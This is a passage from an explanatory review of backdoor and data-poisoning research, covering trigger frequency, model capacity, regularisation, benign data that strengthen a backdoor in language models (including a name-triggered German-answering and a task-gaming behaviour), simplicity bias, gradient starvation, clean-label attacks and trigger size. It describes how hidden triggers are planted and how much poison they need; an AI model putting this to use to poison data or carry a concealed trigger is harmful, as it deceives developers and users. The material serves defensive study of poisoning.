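| powerful | 980 | 42.4% | 21.2% | 100% | 100% |
| capable | 433 | 90.9% | 69.7% | 100% | 100% |
| vigorous | 18 | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

Rarity mattered a lot for logistic regression and naive Bayes, which here received only a numerical summary of each review. The LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, failed only with the most common word. Rarity did not matter for BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models. They can probably recognise the whole inserted sentence, which is rare in film reviews whichever adjective it contains.

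The trigger word's frequency does affect BERT when fewer examples are poisoned. In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) inserted single words at random places in film reviews and looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. That rate rose almost linearly with the share of reviews that contained the word. In percentages, it was at least 0.092 times that share plus about 0.15. A word found in 10% of reviews therefore needed a poisoning rate of at least 1.07%, and an extremely rare word needed about 0.15%.

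The logistic model correctly predicts a straight line, but not its slope. In a balanced dataset, about half the benign reviews containing the word are negative, or 5% of all reviews in this example. Under the model, the poisoned reviews, which are negative reviews relabelled as positive, would have to outnumber these, but BERT needed only about a fifth as many. A likely reason is that a word inserted at random seldom fits its sentence, so BERT can distinguish it from the same word in a reviewer's own prose. Position can also make a common word distinctive. With "director" in 0.5% of the training reviews, the attack succeeded 99.56% of the time when the word always appeared in the same place, and 22.85% when its place varied.

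The evidence from program code is weaker. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested 96 tokens as part of a trigger on three models that describe what a program does, with a new training set for each token. Only 10 of the 10,000 training programs were poisoned, and each token occurred in 0.1% to 1% of the programs. The correlation between a token's frequency and the attack success rate was −0.22, −0.11 and −0.40 for the three models, and −0.11 was not statistically significant. Six tokens that never occurred in the training data beat the average success rate in 17 of 18 tests.

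In one of the three models, the backdoor's success rate was above 88% for every token, although the logistic model would predict failure nearly every time with 10 poisoned programs against 10 to 100 benign ones containing the token. The token was only part of a fixed line of code, and the complete line hardly ever occurs in benign programs. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the rarer of the 96 tokens set off the backdoor on benign programs slightly more often than the more common ones, although this relationship was significant for only one model.

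*BadNL* (2020) likewise found only a slight advantage for rare words, since most of its attacks already succeeded almost every time, leaving little room for a rarer word to do better. Experiments like these can easily miss an effect of word frequency.

How often a trigger appears matters most in the data that plant the backdoor. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested backdoors planted before the user fine-tuned the model on benign text. The nine trigger words appeared between 128 and 40,124 times in the 8,000 fine-tuning examples, and most did not lose their effect as they became more common. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning did not change what the model had learned about these words.

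Attackers usually prefer rare words as triggers, but common words can work better in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that a backdoor in the teacher passed to the student more readily when the trigger's tokens were frequent in the text used for distillation. If a token never occurs in that text, the student has little chance to learn how the teacher responds to it. The study also tried triggers made of common tokens that never all occur together in the benign data, so the student is familiar with each token but not with the full trigger.

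### Spare capacity

Even when no benign example contradicts a trigger, a model can learn it only if the model can represent an exception to the real task. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when this is possible for classifiers with two possible labels, using a quantity called memorization capacity. It concerns separate sets of inputs that the real data practically never produce. The available models can memorize a group of such sets if, whichever label each set is given, at least one model assigns those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on real data. The memorization capacity is the largest number of sets that the models can memorize together.

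Manoj and Blum counted this capacity over the inputs that the permitted triggers can produce. They proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor if the capacity is at least 1 and cannot if it is 0. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers.

If a linear classifier's inputs have d numbers but the benign data occupy only s dimensions, its capacity for backdoors is at least d − s. For example, an image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784. If 100 of the pixels are black in every benign image, s is at most 684, so there is room for at least 100 backdoors. Like the feature t in the logistic model, each of those pixels is zero in all the benign data.

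In some problems, the benign data rule out a backdoor. Suppose a linear classifier must divide a solid ball with a flat plane through the centre, and the benign data reach every part of the ball except the true boundary. Any tilt of the plane mislabels some benign inputs, so the capacity is zero. But data that fill the whole space don't always prevent a backdoor. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier can switch labels up to ten times across that range. If the real task needs only four switches, at least three pairs are left over. Each pair can create an exception at a single point, which random benign data will almost certainly never hit.

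When the models have room for a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of the models and the desired success rate, not on the number of benign examples. The language models that learned a backdoor from about 250 documents in training sets of very different sizes fit this pattern. The theorem assumes that the learner finds a classifier with no training errors. It shows that such a classifier can contain a backdoor, but not how readily gradient descent would find one in a network with billions of weights.

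### Regularisation and backdoor learning curves

Developers usually limit a model's freedom with regularisation, often by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. In the logistic model with 100 poisoned examples, a penalty of (λ/2)u² stops the growth of u where 0.01 × (1 − p) = λu. If λ is 0.0013, u stops just short of 3.89, p stays just under 0.5, and the backdoor fails. If the same penalty applies to a useful feature that appears in half of the examples and starts from the same score, u stops growing where 0.5 × (1 − p) = λu, and p reaches about 0.98. A penalty can therefore suppress a rare feature while hardly affecting a common one.

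Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured this effect by introducing the poison gradually. They trained classifiers on

L(benign examples) + β L(poisoned examples) + λΩ(w)

where Ω(w) measures the size of the weights. At β = 0 the classifier ignores the poison, and at β = 1 each poisoned example counts as much as a benign one. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, with the attacker's label as the correct answer, against β. A steep fall near β = 0 means that the classifier learns the backdoor while the poison still has little weight. The researchers converted the slope at that point into a score between −1 and 1, in which a value near 0 means that the classifier is hardly learning the backdoor.

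Their simpler classifiers separated two classes of pictures, such as the digits 7 and 1 or aeroplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training examples. Weaker regularisation and more poisoned examples made the curves steeper. In some settings, clean accuracy was high and the attack still mostly failed. For a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, the best compromise was strong regularisation and a setting that kept the boundary smooth. The researchers also listed the seven training examples that most influenced the result for a triggered test picture. Many of these examples contained the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when it was heavily restricted.

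No compromise worked as well for the deep networks. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, two standard image classifiers, on ten classes of photographs.

| Poisoning rate | Passes through the data | Attack success rate, ResNet18 | Attack success rate, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

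Clean accuracy was between 95.7% and 98.9% throughout. The larger network was more vulnerable in every row, and so was the network that trained for longer. Cinà and colleagues treat longer training as a form of greater complexity, but it also gives the network more time to learn the trigger, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects. The slope score, estimated close to β = 0, was of little use here because it was above 0.995 for every network, although the success rates ranged from 42% to 95%. ResNet18 after 10 passes had the same score, 0.9955, at both poisoning rates.

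### Benign examples that strengthen a backdoor

In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported in *Homeopathic Learning* that benign examples can strengthen a backdoor. The evidence discussed above suggests only that they leave it unchanged or weaken it. The title refers to homeopathy, whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The researchers told one copy, the teacher, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. Earlier work on subliminal learning had shown that a student model trained on such data can still pick up the teacher's trait if both start from the same weights. The benign examples were number lists that the original model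 wrote for users with other names or no name.

A student that trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never answered ordinary questions in German. A student that trained on the same 5,000 plus 100,000 benign lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question contained the name Michael, and never for other names. Extra training time does not explain the difference, since a student that trained on only the poisoned examples for as many steps still produced no German. A student that trained on twenty times as many poisoned examples, without benign ones, answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

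With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data were poisoned and fell to zero when the data were all benign or all poisoned. The name was also necessary. When Clarke and colleagues removed it from every example in nine versions of the experiment, German answers disappeared in all nine.

The benign examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing the number lists with general instructions left the rate at 0%. In another experiment, the poisoned examples answered a user named Michael with bird names that have been out of use since the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, raised the share of Michael's answers in a nineteenth-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria of a task under a system prompt that asked it to.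 Adding benign examples with an ordinary prompt raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under the gaming prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

The effect also occurs in a small image classifier, without a teacher. Clarke and colleagues first trained the network on ordinary handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7, and on 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Afterwards they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

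| Added to the training data | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s labelled "7" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| 9,000 benign digits from 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 benign digits from 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

These percentages cover only the classes that were never poisoned. On digits from 0 to 4, the patch almost always produced a 7 with or without the added data. In this experiment, the benign digits therefore extended an existing backdoor to classes that had never carried the trigger in training.

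Clarke and colleagues did not find the effect in every case. Training on bad financial advice, for example, made a model misaligned without any benign data. Adding a trigger to that advice and mixing in benign instructions confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, which is a more familiar effect of benign data. Lai, Carlini and colleagues found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) that benign training after the poisoning can also strengthen a backdoor.

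### A regression model of the effect

When every training example is poisoned, the trigger and the task always occur together. A student that drifts towards German could link the drift to the name Michael or to number lists, because the data fit both. Benign number lists rule out the second link.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression with a penalty on large weights. Let θ be the size of the trait in the poisoned examples, A the part that the student links to the task, and B the part that it links to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c benign examples, training minimises

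n_p(θ − A − B)² + q n_c A² + aA² + cB²

Here q measures how closely the benign tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and a and c are the penalties on the two links. The model's assumption is that a is much smaller than c. The reason is that the task fills the whole example while the trigger is a single name, so a small change to the task's weight is enough to produce the trait.

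At the minimum, n_p(θ − A − B) = (a + q n_c)A = cB. Expressing A and the unlearned part, θ − A − B, in terms of B gives B = Lθ, with

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Ordinary chat questions contain the name but no number list, so only B affects the answer, and L is the share of the trait that appears in chat.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and no benign ones, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), which is about 0.03. The student links 96% of the trait to the task. With 100,000 benign examples and q = 1, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. Only 1% of the trait now goes to the task, and 23% remains unlearned. Other values show how the two kinds of example depend on each other:

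| Poisoned examples | Benign examples (q = 1) | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |

This is consistent with the logistic derivation. The benign examples still do not directly affect the trigger's weight, because B does not appear in their term. They keep the task's weight low, so the trigger's weight has to account for the trait.

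Measurements inside two of the students support the explanation. Near the end of the network, telling the original model to answer in German shifts its activations by 736. In a student trained only on poisoned examples, the activations had shifted in the same direction by 100 for questions with the name Michael and by 51 for other questions, and both shifts were too small to change the language of the answers. In a student trained on a mixture of poisoned and benign examples, the shift was 600 for Michael, while for other names the activations moved almost at right angles to that direction.

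Several results do not fit the formula. Without benign examples, L cannot exceed a/(a + c), which is about 0.03 here, however many poisoned examples there are. Yet Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned examples alone. Qwen3-8B also learned to do so from 30,000 poisoned examples alone, in 28% to 70% of answers, when the researchers added the name only after the teacher had written the lists. The formula also predicts that more examples of both kinds should always help. But in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 benign examples produced misaligned answers 70% of the time, while 150,000 of each produced them only 26% of the time.

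The formula also leaves out how training proceeds. Models train on small batches, and with only 500 poisoned examples, the German rate fell again as the researchers added more benign data and many batches no longer contained any poison. Gemma learned the German backdoor with the training algorithm AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent at any of three step sizes. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's weights instead of a small add-on, the backdoor appeared in all nine runs and later vanished completely in six of them.

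## Why is the trigger often learned before the real task?

Image classifiers usually learn the backdoor before the real task. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the logistic model, where a rare trigger gains weight slowly because few examples contain it.

### The loss curves

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a small convolutional network on nine poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Each version used a different attack to poison 10% of the photographs. In all nine cases, the average training loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples than on the benign ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned examples was close to zero after two epochs.

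The three slower attacks were SIG, which lays a wave pattern over the whole picture, and FC and LBA, which work through the network's internal representation of a picture. They also had the lowest attack success rates of the nine, at 99.5% for SIG, 99.1% for LBA and 88.5% for FC, compared with at least 99.7% for the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn stronger attacks faster, but these nine attacks alone give little support for that because only FC was clearly weaker than the others.

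The set-up also favoured the trigger. Each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures, and a poisoning rate of 10% adds the trigger to 5,000 pictures, so the trigger could be as common as any one class. The researchers left out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that developers normally apply to training pictures, because it interferes with backdoors. The curves show averages, and some poisoned examples kept a high loss.

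*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, repeated the measurement on the same photographs with a different network, three attacks, and a range of poisoning rates and trigger strengths. The loss on poisoned examples again fell faster than the loss on benign ones in most settings, and the gap widened with the poisoning rate and the trigger strength. With the small patch that Gu and colleagues had introduced, however, the loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly in some settings. *BackdoorBench* attributes this to small patches not surviving augmentation well. The backdoor still worked very well by the end of training, so a backdoor can succeed even when the model does not learn it before the real task.

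A clean-label attack was another exception. *BackdoorBench* used Li and colleagues' method to select the 500 training examples with the lowest loss early in training. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were at 5%. A likely reason is that at 5% the network still has to learn what the target class looks like, because half of that class's pictures don't carry the trigger. At 10% all of them do, since each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10.

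The benchmark also measured how well the examples agree on the direction in which each weight should move. For each weight, this is the squared mean of the gradient divided by its variance. If four examples produce gradients of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, the ratio is 200. If they produce 2, −1, 1.5 and −1.5, it is about 0.03, because the positive and negative gradients mostly cancel. Averaged over all weights, the ratio was much higher for poisoned examples than for benign ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, especially in early epochs. Poisoned examples all share one target output, while benign examples are spread across ten classes. The poisoned examples also produced larger gradients. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, both differences remained, but there were too few poisoned examples to dominate the updates.

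These measurements come from small models that classify small images, so they are weak evidence about models with billions of weights. They also don't explain why triggers are so easy to learn, though researchers have proposed several reasons.

### Simplicity bias

According to one explanation, gradient descent finds simple rules before complicated ones, and detecting a trigger takes only a very simple rule. But it is hard to define "simple" without just meaning "whatever the network learned first".

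*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity independently of the network, by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. If the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary needs only one piece, a single threshold. If its values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, the boundary needs four pieces.

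They then built datasets in which a simple and a complex feature both predicted the label. In one dataset, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros above cars in one class and ones above trucks in the other. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the photographs, so that a zero could appear above a truck, the networks' outputs hardly changed. When they shuffled the digits instead, accuracy fell to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn. In artificial data, networks relied on a single simple feature even when 249 complex ones also predicted the label.

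In another dataset, the simple feature could classify only 95% of the examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. Networks trained on both still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and a small artificial dataset, but most of the evidence still came from data in which the researchers had chosen the features themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for this in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They give a general definition of a feature and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than the networks in most backdoor experiments.

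A trigger such as a yellow square is simpler to learn than the real task. A network can detect the square with one filter and a single threshold, but it needs a much more complicated boundary to distinguish stop signs from speed-limit signs at every angle and in all weather. *BackdoorBench* interprets its loss curves as showing that the network first learns the simple link from the trigger to the target class, then the harder links from objects to their classes.

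But the networks of Shah and colleagues never learned the complex feature, while a backdoored network also learns the real task. Every picture in their dataset had a digit, so the digit alone was enough. A trigger appears in only a small share of the training data and doesn't help with the rest. Simplicity bias can therefore explain why the network learns the trigger first, and it keeps learning afterwards because of the benign examples.

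A trigger may have advantages besides simplicity. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, classes data poisoning as a spurious correlation introduced on purpose. It also reports that a model may prefer a spurious feature because it is less noisy than the relevant ones, and that in some datasets models prefer one that is no easier to learn. A pasted patch is both simple and nearly free of noise, so experiments with patches cannot separate the two advantages.

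The Dynamic attack is harder to explain by a simple threshold. Its trigger differs from picture to picture, yet it was one of the six attacks whose loss was close to zero after two epochs. Perhaps all its patterns share some trace that a filter can detect. Unless someone identifies that trace, calling the trigger "simple" only restates that the network learned it quickly.

### Gradient starvation

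Simplicity bias concerns which feature a network learns first. Gradient starvation is a mechanism by which a feature learned early can stop the network from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation".

The logistic model is again enough to show how it works. Suppose every picture of a speed-limit sign contains two features that predict its label: the sign's shape, with strength 1, and a yellow square, with strength s. The score is

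z = sa + b

where a is the weight on the square and b is the weight on the shape. Both start at zero. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, each step of gradient descent raises a in proportion to s(1 − p) and b in proportion to 1 − p. The weight a therefore stays s times as large as b, and the square contributes s² times as much to the score as the shape does. Both weights nearly stop growing once p is close to 1, whichever feature was responsible. If training ends when p reaches 0.99, which corresponds to a score of 4.6, the two features share that score as follows:

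| Strength of the square | Score from the square | Score from the shape | Probability from the shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no square) | 0 | 4.60 | 99% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 3 | 4.14 | 0.46 | 61% |
| 10 | 4.55 | 0.05 | 51% |

The shape predicts the label equally well in every row. But when the square is strong, the error disappears before the shape's weight can grow.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a definition. Feature i starves feature j if a rise in the strength of i lowers the trained network's response to j, or in symbols

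dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

where zⱼ* is the response at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens for two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength, in a simplified model of very wide networks.

It also gives a demonstration with an ordinary small network that had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not make the network use the vertical coordinate as well.

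The same effect can occur with photographs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in their training photographs. The network scored 100% on test photographs altered the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones, worse than guessing. Simplicity bias would also predict this result, since brightness is one of the simplest visual features.

An experiment that changes the error signal is better evidence for starvation. In *Gradient Starvation*, a network had to sort coloured digits into low and high ones. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures and the digit's shape in only 75%, but in the test pictures colour usually pointed to the wrong label. After ordinary training, the network scored 23.7%. The researchers then added a penalty on large output scores, which stops the network from becoming so confident that its error vanishes. Accuracy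 rose to 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% of a network that trained on grey digits. The penalised network had still learned to use colour, as tests on pictures without a digit showed, but it had learned the shapes as well. (The researchers used the test data to choose the size of the penalty, so 68.4% is probably optimistic.)

The paper also discusses a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to follow the arrows without learning chess. In a dirty-label attack, only a few positions have an arrow, and it points to the wrong move. The network has to learn chess for all the other positions, and that knowledge doesn't help it where there is an arrow.

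Gradient starvation can weaken a trigger when the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled, yet have no such effect when they are mislabelled. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider a class in which all examples have one feature and a share λ also has a second. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the rarer feature contributes at most λ times as much to the score as the common one. If a trigger appears in 10% of the speed-limit signs, and the natural features of these signs already give a probability of 99.99%, or a score of 9.2, the trigger adds at most 0.92. That is far too little to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned picture shows a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign, so its natural features contradict the label. The error stays large until the network learns the trigger or memorises the picture.

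Starvation alone does not explain why one feature initially gets ahead. In the table above, the square wins because it starts out stronger. The experiment by Shah and colleagues with the less accurate simple feature also fits this account poorly. The simple feature misclassified about 5% of the training examples, which the complex features could have classified correctly. The networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data, which suggests that they memorised most of the remaining examples rather than learning the complex features.

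### Feature strength

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) treats a trigger as an ordinary feature of the data with a very strong effect, and defines strength by the difference one more training example makes.

Let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with a certain feature when exactly k training examples contain that feature and the tested picture is not among them. The output here is a margin, which is higher the more clearly the model prefers the label that comes with the picture. The strength of the feature is

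s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the margin is 1.00 with 100 such examples and 1.03 with 101, the strength at k = 100 is the difference, 0.03. One more picture of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve a model's accuracy on that breed, but one more picture with grass in it changes very little.

To measure this for a trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The halves contained different numbers of poisoned pictures, so they could group the models by that number and average each group's outputs. The margin on pictures with the square rose steadily as the number of poisoned pictures increased, while the margin on clean pictures did not change.

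The experiment used 500 poisoned pictures, so a random half of the training data contained about 250 of them, and between 228 and 272 in roughly 95% of cases. The results therefore show how much one more poisoned picture adds when there are already about 250, but not how the backdoor begins. The experiment also compares fully trained models, so it does not directly measure how early in training they learned the trigger.

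Khaddaj and colleagues argue that triggers are nothing special, based on three natural-looking examples. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept the correct label "cat". Models trained on these pictures then tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model answer "tennis ball" even though they hadn't changed the training data. They also cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made models more likely to answer "deer".

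From these cases, Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. The argument is convincing for hats, because a picture of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labeled, and nothing in it shows whether an attacker added the hat. The antlers and tennis balls support a weaker claim. Like a trigger, they can override everything else in a picture, but the model was right to learn them, because antlers are evidence of a deer and a picture with a tennis ball in it does contain a tennis ball.

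This definition of strength works poorly when an attack uses many poisoned examples. In one dirty-label attack with a poisoning rate of 5%, models trained on random halves of the data each saw about 1,250 poisoned pictures. The backdoor worked, but its measured strength was essentially zero because the output had stopped rising and one more example made no difference. When models trained on 30% of the data instead, or about 750 poisoned pictures, the measured strength was much higher. A trigger's strength therefore depends on how many poisoned examples the model has seen. If the output starts low and ends high, it must rise steeply somewhere in between, but that can happen well below the number of examples the attacker actually used.

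This also limits what the idea can explain. Strength is defined by the effect on the model, so any trigger that works must have been strong at some k. Khaddaj and colleagues see this close tie to the attack's success as an advantage, and it may be one for finding poisoned examples. But explaining early learning requires something more, such as simplicity or a lack of noise, to show why the output rises steeply for a red square and slowly for grass.

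### Clean-label attacks as a test

Under all three explanations, a network should quickly learn a trigger that is common, constant and conspicuous, so the loss curves for dirty-label attacks do not distinguish between them. Clean-label attacks are more informative because the trigger is just as simple, but the network can get the label right without it.

If simplicity were all that mattered, the network should still favour the trigger. Starvation predicts that the natural features will remove most of the error and leave the trigger with little weight, but that the trigger will gain weight if the natural features are made less useful. Feature strength makes no firm prediction. In a clean-label attack, g(0) is already high because the model classifies the pictures correctly without the trigger, and g does not measure the trigger's effect on pictures from other classes.

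*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reports this test on CIFAR-10. Just 75 poisoned pictures with wrong labels, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to create a very effective backdoor. When the poisoned pictures had correct labels, even 1,250 of them, a quarter of the target class, produced an attack success rate above 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

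Next, the researchers made the poisoned pictures harder to recognise while keeping the labels plausible to a person. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other changed the pixels slightly to raise the loss of a separate classifier. With the second method, 75 poisoned pictures produced attack success rates above 50% for half of the classes. Stronger changes made the attack more successful but the labels less convincing.

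Khaddaj and colleagues later tested both kinds of clean-label attack at a nominal poisoning rate of 5%. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger fell from about 87% to 71.7% when the trigger was the only change to the poisoned pictures, and to 41.9% when those pictures were also made harder to recognise.

Turner and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the poisoned pictures usually helped the attack, but adding a lot made it fail, even though heavy noise removes more of the natural features. Their explanation is that a picture of pure noise has no natural features to compete with the trigger, so the model can fit it by learning only a weak link between the trigger and the class. That link is too weak to override the natural features of a clear picture.

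The logistic model reproduces this. Suppose training raises the trigger's weight only until the poisoned picture reaches a probability of 99% (a score of 4.6), without changing the other weights. The attacker then adds the trigger to a clear picture of another class, whose natural features contribute −5.

| Poisoned picture in training | Score from its natural features | Score the trigger has to add | Probability of the target class in the attack |
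|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of the target class | 5 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Mostly noise | 0 | 4.6 | 40% |
| Resembles another class to the network | −5 | 9.6 | 99% |

A dirty-label attack belongs in the last row, since its poisoned pictures show a class other than their label. The small pixel changes have a similar effect, because the picture still looks like a dog to a person but has features that a network associates with something else.

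The loss during training supports this account. For 300 poisoned pictures of cars, Turner and colleagues found that the loss was about the same as for benign pictures, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from those 300 pictures, the loss was high at every stage of training. The network had learned to label them by the trigger and had not gone on to learn their natural features. When every picture in the target class was poisoned, the network misclassified the entire class without the trigger, much as a reader of the chess book would be lost without the arrows. (These pictures had also been made harder to recognise, so starvation may not deserve all the credit.)

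Language models show a similar gap between the two kinds of attack. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that dirty-label attacks needed at least 25 times fewer poisoned examples than clean-label ones to reach a comparable or higher success rate. At low poisoning rates, the models sometimes failed to learn the clean-label backdoor.

The failed clean-label attacks are the clearest evidence against simplicity bias as a complete explanation, because the networks largely did not learn a very simple feature that was available to them. The bias may still determine which of several useful features a network learns first. But a feature also has to reduce error that the other features have left, and gradient starvation predicts this better than simplicity bias does.

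### When the trigger is the harder feature to learn

Augmentation can reverse a trigger's advantage. Turner and colleagues found that random crops and flips made a patch in one corner almost useless. When they copied the patch to all four corners, so that some of it always survived, the attack worked better with augmentation than without. They suggest that augmentation makes the photographs harder to classify, so the network relies more on a trigger that stays visible. This would also fit the slow start of the small patch in *BackdoorBench*. A trigger's consistency across the pictures the network receives matters more than how simple it looks to a person.

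In Clarke and colleagues' number-list experiments, a language model trained only on the poisoned lists did not learn the trigger. Learning the task left too little training signal for the trigger until the researchers added benign lists.

This is hard to square with a fixed ranking of features by simplicity, since the trigger was a user's first name, about as simple a cue as text can contain. It also complicates explanations based on feature strength, because the effect of the same poisoned examples depended on the benign examples around them. Clarke and colleagues conclude that anyone who inspects training examples one at a time can underestimate the backdoors the whole dataset may produce.

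## How does the size of a trigger affect the attack?

A larger trigger usually raises the attack success rate, most clearly when the attacker poisons only a few examples. In some experiments, though, a larger trigger did no better or did worse. Size also means something different for a patch, a phrase and a sound.

### Measuring the size of a trigger

The size of a patch depends on its area and on its contrast with the picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the patch changes k pixels by an amount c each, it moves the picture x a distance of

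‖T(x) − x‖ = c√k

A 5 × 5 patch that changes every pixel by 1 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 1 × √25 = 5. A 10 × 10 patch that changes every pixel by 0.5 moves it the same distance, but a network may detect one patch more easily than the other.

A trigger's contrast can matter even when its area stays the same. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained networks to drive a simulated racing car by imitating recorded driving. They put a three-by-three-pixel patch on 5% of the frames in which the recorded driver accelerated, or about 2.3% of all frames, and left the recorded actions unchanged. A plain red patch made the network accelerate in 96.5% of cases, while a patch of noise around mid-grey did so in 80.4%. Without poisoning, the figure was 30.8%. The red patch was also more uniform than the noise, so contrast may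 not explain the whole difference.

The size of a trigger phrase is the number of words or tokens in it. The length of the surrounding text also matters, since five words are 10% of a 50-word message but only 1% of a 500-word review.

Sound triggers vary in duration and loudness. Researchers usually measure the loudness relative to the speech in decibels, and every 3 decibels roughly doubles the energy. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) tested clicks at three levels, from about half to about twice the energy of the speech. It also varied the loudness in training, because an attacker in a real room cannot control exactly how loud the trigger is at the microphone.

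A sound that drowns out the speech would confuse any model, so a test with a trigger that loud couldn't show whether a backdoor caused the errors. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) therefore limited the duration and volume of their triggers, which included a siren and a barking dog. They checked that adding these sounds made little difference to models without a backdoor.

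### Eleven thousand image classifiers

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, report the most systematic measurements of patch size, from 11,120 backdoored models. They used four standard networks (AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet) and three sets of pictures: the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. The attacks were dirty-label. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% and tried square patches in five positions and up to three colours, training five models for each setting. (The total seems to count green patches on MNIST, which they did not test because the digits are grey. Without those, it would be 9,920.)

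The patches were 4%, 6% or 8% as wide and as tall as the picture. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, which the researchers enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels, each side was about 5, 8 or 10 pixels long. The largest patch covered only 0.64% of the picture.

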